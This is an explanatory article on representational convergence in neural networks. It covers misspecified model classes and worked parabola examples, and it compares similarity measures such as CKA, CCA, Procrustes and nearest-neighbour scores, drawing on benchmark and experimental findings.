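# Do different neural networks learn the same internal representations? Convergence, divergence and the effect of misspecified model classes

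## Representations, model classes and what misspecification means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. The function works in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The list of activations that a layer produces for one input is the representation of that input at that layer. For example, a photograph might enter a network as tens of thousands of pixel brightnesses and become a list of 512 numbers at a middle layer. The distance between the lists for two photographs measures how similarly that layer represents them.

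Separately trained networks often arrange the same inputs in similar ways, even when their designs and training data differ. Researchers disagree about how far the similarity goes and what causes it. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they get larger. The similarity could also come from limitations the networks share. Distinguishing these explanations requires some vocabulary from statistics, because when a network cannot match its data exactly, what it learns depends on the network as well as on the data.

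In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a deep learning system by its architecture, dataset, task (a numerical objective, the loss) and learning rule. They point out that experimenters can record every weight and activation during training.

### One input, two networks

A very small network might have a single number x as input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit uses the ReLU rule, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output layer adds the two and subtracts 1/6, so the network computes |x| − 1/6. The input 0.5 has the hidden representation (0.5, 0) and the input −0.5 has (0, 0.5), but both produce the output 1/3.

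Suppose a second network has hidden units that compute ReLU(−2x) and ReLU(2x), and an output layer that halves each activation, adds the results and subtracts 1/6. It represents 0.5 as (0, 1) and again outputs 1/3. Compared with the original network, the units have swapped places and the activations have doubled. The distances between the inputs' representations have therefore all doubled, which leaves their arrangement unchanged. The two networks represent inputs alike even though all four weights differ.

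Larger networks allow many changes to their weights that leave the output the same. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! reorderings for a layer of d units (3,628,800 for ten units), plus one free positive scaling factor per unit. Reordering works with any nonlinear rule, but rescaling needs a rule like ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output, and fails for smooth S-shaped rules such as the sigmoid. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes other changes that preserve the output, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

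Some of these changes do disturb the arrangement. Suppose the hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−100x), and the output layer divides the second activation by 100. The network still computes |x| − 1/6, but the inputs −0.4 and −0.5 now lie 10 apart in the hidden layer, while 0.4 and 0.5 lie 0.1 apart. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, state the general result that, in networks with a linear output layer, multiplying the representation by any invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged. So two networks can behave identically but arrange their inputs differently. Comparing networks therefore means comparing their weights, behaviour and representations separately.

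### Model classes and approximation error

A model class is the set of functions that a given architecture can compute as its weights range over all allowed values. The class is called realizable if it contains the true target, and misspecified if no member is exactly right. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) regards realizability as a clean mathematical starting point and misspecification as the more common situation in modern deep learning, where some members may still come close enough to the target to be useful.

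The best-in-class model is the best member of a model class, and the approximation error is the gap between that model and the truth. *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (2026) uses a similar term, "best-in-class target", for the member with the lowest loss when the truth lies outside the class.

Neural networks of a fixed size can also be misspecified, even though neural networks are famous for being able to approximate anything. The universal approximation theorem, in the form Zhao gives, covers networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Such networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. But the theorem lets the number of hidden units grow without limit, and any actual network has a fixed number. With one input,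 the graph of a finite ReLU network is a chain of straight segments, so the network can't compute x² exactly on an interval. Every class of fixed-size ReLU networks is therefore misspecified for x², although the large ones are only slightly so.

Model classes can also be misspecified in representation learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching items, such as two views of one object, vectors with a high similarity. The ideal similarity is the logarithm of how many times more often the two items occur together than they would by chance. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) finds that, for data from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, the ideal similarity has infinite rank, so the inner product of two vectors with finitely many coordinates cannot reproduce it exactly. The approximation error shrinks as the vectors gain coordinates.

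### Three classes and one parabola

To see how a misspecified class fits data, let the target be y = x², with x uniform on [−1, 1] and no noise, and let the loss be mean squared error.

For straight lines, a + bx, the best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Here the covariance is the average of x³, which is zero because every positive value has a negative counterpart. The best line is therefore flat, at the average of x², which is 1/3, so its predictions do not depend on x even though x completely determines y. Its error is the variance of x², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089.

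The next model class contains functions of the form a + bu, where u = |x|. Since u is uniform between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and its covariance with u² is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. The best-fitting slope b is therefore 1, and a is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The small networks above compute this function. Its error is 4/45 − 1/12 = 1/180, or about 0.006.

The last model class contains functions of u that take one value below a switching point t and another above it. The error is smallest when each level equals the average of u² on its side, which is t²/3 below t and (1 + t + t²)/3 above. At the best switching point, the target t² must lie halfway between the two levels, since otherwise moving the switch slightly would reduce the error. That condition simplifies to 4t² − t − 1 = 0, so t = (1 + √17)/8, about 0.64. The levels are about 0.137 and 0.683, and the error is about 0.020.

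| Class | Best member | Mean squared error | Output at x = 0.1 | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (the target) | x² | 0 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.810 |
| Lines in x | 1/3 | 0.089 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lines in u | u − 1/6 | 0.006 | −0.067 | 0.333 | 0.733 |
| Two-level steps in u | 0.137 if u < 0.64, otherwise 0.683 | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.683 |

We can treat each model's output as a one-dimensional representation of its input. The line maps all inputs to a single point. The function u − 1/6 orders the inputs by size and spaces them evenly, whereas the parabola spreads large inputs further apart. The step function sorts the inputs into two groups, with 0.1 and 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other. These representations differ because each class preserves a different feature of the same data, not because of noise, chance or careless fitting. The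 mean squared difference between the step function and u − 1/6 is about 0.026, which is larger than either function's mean squared error against the true function.

Zhao notes that threshold units, which switch from 0 to 1 at a set point, produce steps, while ReLU units produce hinges. Changing the nonlinear rule is therefore enough to move a small network from one row of the table to another.

The best approximation also depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose y is still x², but x is now uniform between 0 and 1. The best straight line becomes x − 1/6, with error 1/180, so the linear fit, which previously discarded the input entirely, now preserves its order. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that whenever the true relation is curved, the slope of the best line depends on where the inputs fall. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that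 this dependence disappears when the true relation is linear. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore learn different approximations of the same relation just because their training data cover different regions.

### Too little data and imperfect training

Approximation error is only one reason a trained network's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide this excess loss into three parts. Approximation error is the lowest expected loss within the model class minus the lowest expected loss of any function. Estimation error, which they call statistical error, arises because training uses a finite sample instead of the whole population. Optimization error is the amount by which the training algorithm falls short of the best possible fit to that sample. Their basic inequality states that the expected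 excess loss is at most the approximation error, plus the expected optimization error, plus twice the expected value of the largest gap, across the class, between loss on the sample and loss on the population.

We can calculate all three errors for the parabola. If the sample contains only x = 0, 0.5 and 1, the least-squares line is x − 1/12, and its error over the full interval from −1 to 1 is about 0.596. Of this, 0.089 is approximation error, which no line can avoid. The remaining 0.507 is estimation error, which a larger sample would shrink towards zero. Buja and colleagues stress that a curved true function and randomly placed inputs are enough to cause this kind of variability, even without noise in the data. If a training run with unlimited data stopped early at the constant 0.2, it would add an optimization error of (1/3 − 0.2)², about 0.018, to the approximation error. More training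 would remove this addition.

The optimization term is a later addition to the two-part split. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits it to Bottou and Bousquet, who argued that when computing time is the main constraint, a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to a fraction of it.

With unlimited data and perfect training, only approximation error remains. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a bound with the same structure for language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text, under simplifying assumptions. One part of the error falls as a power of the amount of data and another as a power of model size. Once data are abundant relative to the model's capacity, the part that depends on size dominates. Models that look different may therefore be short of data or may have reached the limits of different model classes,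 and more data would help only in the first case.

### What maximum likelihood finds in a wrong class

The parabola example uses squared error, but language models and many classifiers are trained by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The classical theory of maximum likelihood assumed that the model class contains the true source of the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, the econometrician Halbert White (1982) asked whether the estimate still converges without that assumption, and whether the limit means anything.

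It does converge, under regularity conditions, to the member of the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. White credits Berk and Huber with first considering the question of convergence, independently of each other. If g is the true distribution and f is the model's, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = E[log g(X) − log f(X)],

where the average E runs over data X from the true source. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping g and f generally changes its value.

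Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument for White's result. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of a model f approaches E[log f(X)], which equals E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f). The first term does not depend on f, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the divergence. If a single member of the class has the smallest divergence, the estimate tends to that member. Statisticians call its parameter pseudo-true.

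The notes fit an exponential distribution as an example, and the estimated rate is one divided by the sample mean. As the sample grows, the fitted distribution therefore converges to an exponential with the same mean as the true source, whatever positive distribution that is. The mean is the only feature of the source it retains. White cautions that the estimate may or may not be right about a particular quantity of interest, and here it is right about the mean.

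Squared error is a special case. For two Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ², the divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². If the data are the parabola plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance, White's theorem predicts that maximum likelihood fits converge to the limits in the table above.

The theorem in this form assumes a single best parameter value, but a neural network with hidden units never has one because of the reorderings and rescalings described earlier. At most, the theorem can identify the best distribution of outputs. It does not determine which weights produce that distribution or, as the example with the factor of 100 showed, how the hidden layer arranges the inputs. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) notes that, for models that predict text, representations with the same ideal loss can differ in how easily a restricted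 class approximates them. An architecture's limits can therefore affect which of several equally good representations a network ends up near.

### Agreement and truth

Models sometimes agree because they approach the truth. For the parabola x², the best chain of n straight segments has error 4/(45n⁴), which is 4/45 for one segment (the flat line), 1/180 for two and 1/2880 for four. Step functions also improve as they gain levels, though more slowly. The best fits from these two classes start far apart and become more similar because both approach x².

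But two classes can also agree without any such progress. If we replace the straight lines with cubics of the form a + bx + cx³, the best member is still the constant 1/3, because x³, like x, takes opposite values at x and −x and so doesn't improve the fit. The two classes agree exactly, but each has an error of 4/45. Shi and colleagues likewise observe that two inaccurate models can learn representations that agree on the same wrong relation, so agreement between models doesn't show that they have recovered the truth.

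Similarity between representations can mislead even when the networks have learned their tasks completely. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify inputs by an easy linear feature and by a hard nonlinear one, and did both perfectly on new data. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard feature for about 5 percent. If many networks share that bias, they may look alike mainly because they all represent the easy features strongly.

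Approximation error can make models more different or more alike, and both happen with the parabola. The step function and u − 1/6 differ from each other by more than either differs from the true function, while the line and the cubic, which lack the same kind of function, coincide exactly.

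## How the similarity of two representations is measured

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same n inputs and record the activations at one layer of each. The activations form two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y come from the same input, but column 5 of X has no particular connection with column 5 of Y, and the matrices may have different numbers of columns.

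Comparing the matrices column by column is misleading for the two small networks that compute |x| − 1/6. The first unit computes ReLU(x) in one network and ReLU(−2x) in the other. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], these two columns have a correlation of −0.6, which makes the networks look opposed. But if we swap the columns of one matrix, each matched pair has a correlation of exactly 1. A useful measure therefore has to ignore the order of the units, and perhaps many other differences.

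### Which differences to ignore

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either matrix leaves the score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the usual invariances in a hierarchy. Reordering the units is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Orthogonal transformations are a special case of invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and shear the arrangement. A measure may also be invariant to multiplying all activations by one positive number or to adding the same vector to every row. Most measures begin by subtracting each column's mean, which removes any added vector. X and Y below are centred in this way.

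Each invariance is a judgement that some difference doesn't matter, and that judgement can be wrong. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotating the vectors would destroy the meaning of the axes, so a similarity measure for them should not be invariant to rotation.

The main dispute is whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer's weights can undo any such map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that stretching a representation affects how training proceeds. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also find that separately trained networks have similar large principal components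 (the directions that account for most of the variance), and a measure that ignores stretching discards this agreement.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores every invertible linear map. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y whose correlation, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, with correlation ρ₂, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the width of the narrower matrix. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares:

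R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p²) / p.

The plain mean of the correlations ρᵢ gives a low-variance direction that is mostly noise as much weight as one that carries most of the variance. Two variants try to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components but uses a weighted mean. The weight of ρᵢ is the sum of |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| over the columns xⱼ of X, where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from X.

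Unlike CCA, neither SVCCA nor PWCCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, as Kornblith and colleagues note. SVCCA is invariant only to maps that leave the retained subspace unchanged. PWCCA's weights depend on the individual columns of X, so even rotating X can change the score.

Full invariance has a serious drawback when layers are wide. Suppose two networks, each with two units, are given two photographs of cats and one of a truck. Each network represents the photographs as the corners of a triangle. One triangle might have the cats close together and the truck far away, while the other has a cat right next to the truck. CCA still gives the pair a perfect score, because stretching and shearing can turn any centred triangle into any other. The same is true of any two networks of this width, unless one of them puts all three photographs on a line.

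Kornblith and colleagues prove the general result. Let X and Y both have n rows, at least n columns and rank n. We can add rows to make them square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then also invertible, and XA = Y. Any measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same score when each is compared with any other matrix. With centred columns, the problem already appears at width n − 1, as the triangles show. More data would help, but some image networks have layers with more units than the training set has images.

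### Comparing the inputs with each other

Another approach avoids matching columns altogether. It compares the inputs with each other inside each network, and then compares the two sets of results.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds an n × n table for each network, containing the similarity or distance between its representations of every pair of inputs. It then computes the correlation between the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal of one table and the matching entries of the other. The score's invariances depend on the similarity or distance measure and the type of correlation. With Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, for example, the score does not change under rotation, scaling or any other change that keeps the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest.

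Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the tables. The same number comes from a formula in terms of units:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scaling, but not stretching. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA that uses whitened dissimilarities. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a function that gives more weight to nearby pairs, though Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both in most of their experiments.

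CKA and CCA both add up squared overlaps between the principal directions of X and those of Y, but CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances along the two directions. Multiplying one hidden unit of the small network by 100, as in the earlier example, leaves CCA between the old and new hidden layers at 1 but lowers CKA to about 0.82. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can bring linear CKA close to zero between networks that compute the same function.

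### The parabola again

When each matrix has a single column, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the columns, so we can compute it for the models fitted to x². Shifting or scaling a column doesn't change this value, so u − 1/6 scores the same as u = |x|.

The squared correlation between |x| and the truth is 15/16, or 0.94, since their squared covariance is 1/144 and their variances are 1/12 and 4/45. Between the best two-level step function and the truth, it is 0.77, the share of variance that the step function explains. Between |x| and the step function, it is 3t(1 − t), where t is the point at which the step function switches levels. Here t is about 0.64, which gives 0.69.

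The two misspecified fits agree less with each other than either does with the truth. Someone who could compare the fits only with each other would get 0.69 and might conclude that at least one modelled the data poorly, even though they explain 94 and 77 percent of the variance. The best straight line is flat, so its centred column is zero and the formula gives 0/0 instead of a score.

### Rotating one arrangement onto the other

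The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how well the arrangements match after the best possible rotation or reflection. If the matrices have different widths, we can pad the narrower one with columns of zeros. The squared distance is

min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where Q ranges over orthogonal matrices and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually scale X and Y to size 1 first, which makes the measure ignore overall scale and puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. For the parabola, it is 0.06 between |x| and the truth, 0.24 between the step function and the truth, and 0.34 between the two fits, so the order is the same as with CKA.

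The two measures can still disagree sharply about weak directions. Suppose X has one singular value of 10 and nine of 2, and Y is a copy of X without the nine weaker directions, which account for 26 percent of the variance of X. Linear CKA is still 0.993, because it squares the singular values and then squares them again when computing the sizes of the tables. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.29, which makes the loss much easier to notice.

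### Nearest neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only local information. For each input, we find the k closest other inputs in X and the k closest in Y, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs. It is 1 if the two lists match for every input and 0 if they never share a neighbour. A related measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the same count by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists, so two lists of 10 that share 5 neighbours score 5/15 instead of 5/10.

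The score ignores any change that leaves each input with the same neighbours, such as rotation, scaling, or moving two tight clusters further apart. Shi and colleagues stress that it does not constrain the distances themselves. It behaves quite differently from CKA on the parabola. |x| and x² put the inputs in the same order, so with many inputs and a small k the score between them is close to 1. The step function gives thousands of inputs exactly the same value, so their nearest neighbours are arbitrary.

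The score also depends on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it must approach 1 as k approaches the total number of inputs, since both lists then contain nearly everything. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which made this measure central to the debate, used k = 10. It reports a rise in alignment that reaches only 0.16, and leaves open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. Such a score is hard to interpret partly because it has to be compared with what unrelated representations would get, which is about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs and k = 10. CKA also has a chance level, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the standard version tends to 1 even for random matrices as the units increasingly outnumber the inputs.

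### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a simple map, often a linear one. They train only this map and then measure how well the combined network performs the task. If it performs about as well as the original networks, B's late layers can use the representation that A's early layers produce.

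A linear joining map can undo any invertible linear change to A's representation, so such changes don't affect the result of stitching. The map must be simple, since a powerful one could solve part of the task itself. Stitching A into B may also work better than stitching B into A.

Stitching and similarity scores can disagree. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) finds stitched networks that perform well although CKA at the join is low. High CKA doesn't guarantee a working join either. Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged but can make the stitched network fail, because B's late layers were trained on activations in a particular orientation.

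| Measure | Changes it ignores | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Does each layer contain the same information, up to a linear map? |
| SVCCA | Rotation, scaling | Do the stronger directions contain the same information? |
| PWCCA | Scaling | Can the directions that matter most to X's units also be found in Y? |
| RSA, with distances and ranks | Rotation, scaling | Do the networks agree on which pairs of inputs are closer? |
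| Linear CKA | Rotation, scaling | Do the inputs vary in the same way along the strongest directions? |
| Procrustes, with matrices scaled to size 1 | Rotation, scaling | How closely can a rotation fit one arrangement to the other? |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that preserves neighbours | Does each input have the same close neighbours? |
| Linear stitching | Any invertible linear map of A's layer | Can B's late layers do their task with A's representation? |

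*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) classifies similarity measures along two axes. One is whether a measure depends on which points are near each other or on the actual distances between them, and the other is whether it works locally or across the whole dataset. None of these measures identifies which features two networks share. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) give this limitation as a reason to compare individual features instead in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*.

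### Testing the measures

To test a measure, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity they already know, and nobody has a general way to get them. Kornblith and colleagues assumed that if two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should resemble the corresponding layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer. They trained ten small image networks and used each measure to match layers across them. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 percent of the time, while no version of CCA exceeded 15.1 percent. On Transformers trained to translate English into German, however, all the measures passed this test, and some versions of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA at several points in the network.

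If researchers use this kind of test to choose a measure because it finds that separately trained networks correspond, they can't treat the correspondence as an independent discovery. The assumption is only about which layer is most similar, though, so it doesn't determine how high the score should be.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether a measure responds to changes that affect what a representation is good for, and not to other changes. They first compared pairs of BERT language networks that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10, and Procrustes distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

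They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a simple classifier on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once the distance to the original exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. PWCCA detected it after about 55 percent of the components were deleted, when accuracy had fallen from 80 to 75 percent. Procrustes detected it at about 85 percent, when accuracy was 70 percent. CKA detected it only at 97 percent, when accuracy was 63 percent and guessing would give 50. As the example with one strong direction and nine weak ones shows, this is because CKA depends so heavily on the strongest directions that the others can be removed with little effect on it.

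In their larger benchmarks, Ding and colleagues replaced the assumption about seeds with measured differences in behaviour. For a set of networks, they computed how strongly each network's distance from the most accurate one correlated with the gap in accuracy between them. When the networks differed in seed and layer depth, the rank correlation on the film-review task was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA. When components were deleted, it was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA. Procrustes was always close to the best measure on these tests, so they recommend it as a starting point.

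Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds, which the paper first treated as a fault, reflected real differences between networks. Among 100 BERT networks fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut ranged from near zero to almost 60 percent. Differences in representation measured on ordinary sentences alone correlated with these differences in accuracy, at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. In a harder test, on networks with different seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

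### How a few points can change CKA

CKA can also be too sensitive. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a set of representations and make a copy in which some points stay in place while the rest all move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] × √d,

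where ρ is the share of points that stay, m is their mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original points and d is the effective number of dimensions. The formula follows from CKA's weighting by variance. Once the gap between the two groups is large, almost all the variance of the copy lies along that gap, and the score depends only on how much the original varied between the same two groups.

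In an extreme case, all the points move except one, which after centring is the same as moving a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001. If the outlier had average length and the effective dimension were 100, CKA would fall to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points kept exactly the same arrangement.

Davari and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In its last hidden layer, they moved the points for one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries that separated the classes. CKA dropped to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier labelled over 90 percent of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving a single point also lowered CKA, but only when the point moved very far.

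They also retrained the network to produce CKA scores of their choice while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9 percent to 85.4 percent both when they maximized CKA between the first and last layers and when they minimized CKA between all layers. In a network retrained to make all its layers look similar, a group of points from one class had moved away from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the training was not designed to produce this.

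These manipulations show that CKA can mislead, but not how often it does in ordinary networks, and Davari and colleagues say that some of them may rarely occur in practice. Outliers do occur naturally, though. They cite earlier work which found that high CKA between many late layers of large networks came from a few dominant images. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise can also distort the score. Adding many units of strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to the order of √(k/P), where k is the dimension of the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and P = 10,000, that is about 0.03.

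### Six tests, 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests use networks that differ only in their random seed and check whether lower similarity goes with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three tests train groups of networks under different conditions and check whether networks score as more similar within a group than between groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the input predicts the label, or how heavily the training inputs are altered. The last test checks whether neighbouring layers of one network score as more similar than distant ones.

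The table gives some of the results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image network, on photographs. For random labels and shortcuts, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. For layer order, the score is a rank correlation.

| Measure | Random labels, BERT | Random labels, ResNet18 | Shortcuts, BERT | Shortcuts, ResNet18 | Layer order, BERT | Layer order, ResNet18 |
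| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard neighbours | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

A measure can work on one network and fail on another. All five measures detected the shortcuts in ResNet18, but none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on those in BERT. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but did little better than chance on ResNet18's. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity was best for images. A finding about convergence that rests on one measure in one domain may therefore not carry over to another domain.

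These tests also depend on assumptions about which networks should differ. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups behaved as intended, but networks that behave alike can still work differently inside, and a measure that detected such a difference would receive a lower score.

Small technical choices also had large effects. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one that scales each matrix to size 1 and one that doesn't. On BERT with random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations evidently helped distinguish networks that had memorized random labels from those that had learned real ones, and scaling removed that information.

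## Image networks trained separately

The simplest comparison is between two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Because the model class and the data are the same, any difference between the trained networks is due to chance in the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

### Matching single units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in *Convergent Learning*, using four networks modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They trained all four on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of new images correctly. Each network has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so a unit here means one filter.

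For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Some units had almost perfect counterparts, but 17 percent of units in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth.

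A unit with no single counterpart in another network may still correspond to a combination of that network's units. For example, one network might use six filters to represent faces and another five. Li and colleagues therefore trained linear maps to predict each unit in one network from the units in another, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted each unit almost as well as the whole layer did. In the second layer, the average was 2.5.

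From the third layer on, the maps predicted poorly even without the penalty. The networks may differ there, or the maps may have trained badly. There is some evidence of bad training. A light penalty reduced the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423, so the map without a penalty had evidently overfitted or not finished training.

### Matching whole layers

Matching layers between networks is a much easier test than matching individual units. The table gives the full results of Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Guessing would pick the right layer about one time in ten.

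| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
| --- | --- |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression (variance in one layer explained by the other) | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division by the sizes of the tables | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with extra weight on nearby pairs, three settings | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |

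Linear CKA's success depends on the division in its formula. Without the division, a layer with large activations can get a high score with every other layer, and accuracy drops to 22.2 percent.

In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10 (ten). These were mainly the dimensions with the most variance, so two networks can have a high CKA score and still differ greatly in the other dimensions.

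Kornblith and colleagues also compared these networks with networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The early layers were similar across the two datasets and much less similar to those of untrained networks. The later layers were not similar across the datasets. Because the design was the same, their extra difference comes from the data and the task.

### Do larger networks agree more?

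In the same paper, CKA between networks with different starting weights approached 1 as the layers got wider, and it did so at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. Each network was generally more similar to others of its own width than to the widest network.

Approximation error could explain part of this. As with the segments and steps fitted to the parabola, networks of different widths should become more alike as their errors shrink. Consistent with this, similarity to the widest network rose with width. If each width has its own best approximation, that would also explain why networks are most similar to others of the same width.

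But approximation error can't explain why two networks of the same width became more alike as width increased, because they had the same model class. In these experiments, extra width must also have reduced the effect of chance.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that some layers of large networks learn very different representations when training is repeated with a new random seed. They trained ResNets, whose layers add their input to their output, on CIFAR-10, with up to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width. The large networks developed a long run of layers with nearly identical representations, which the paper calls a block structure. This block appeared with every seed, but its representations differed greatly from one seed to the next. Small networks had no such block, and their layers matched across seeds about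 as well as within a single network.

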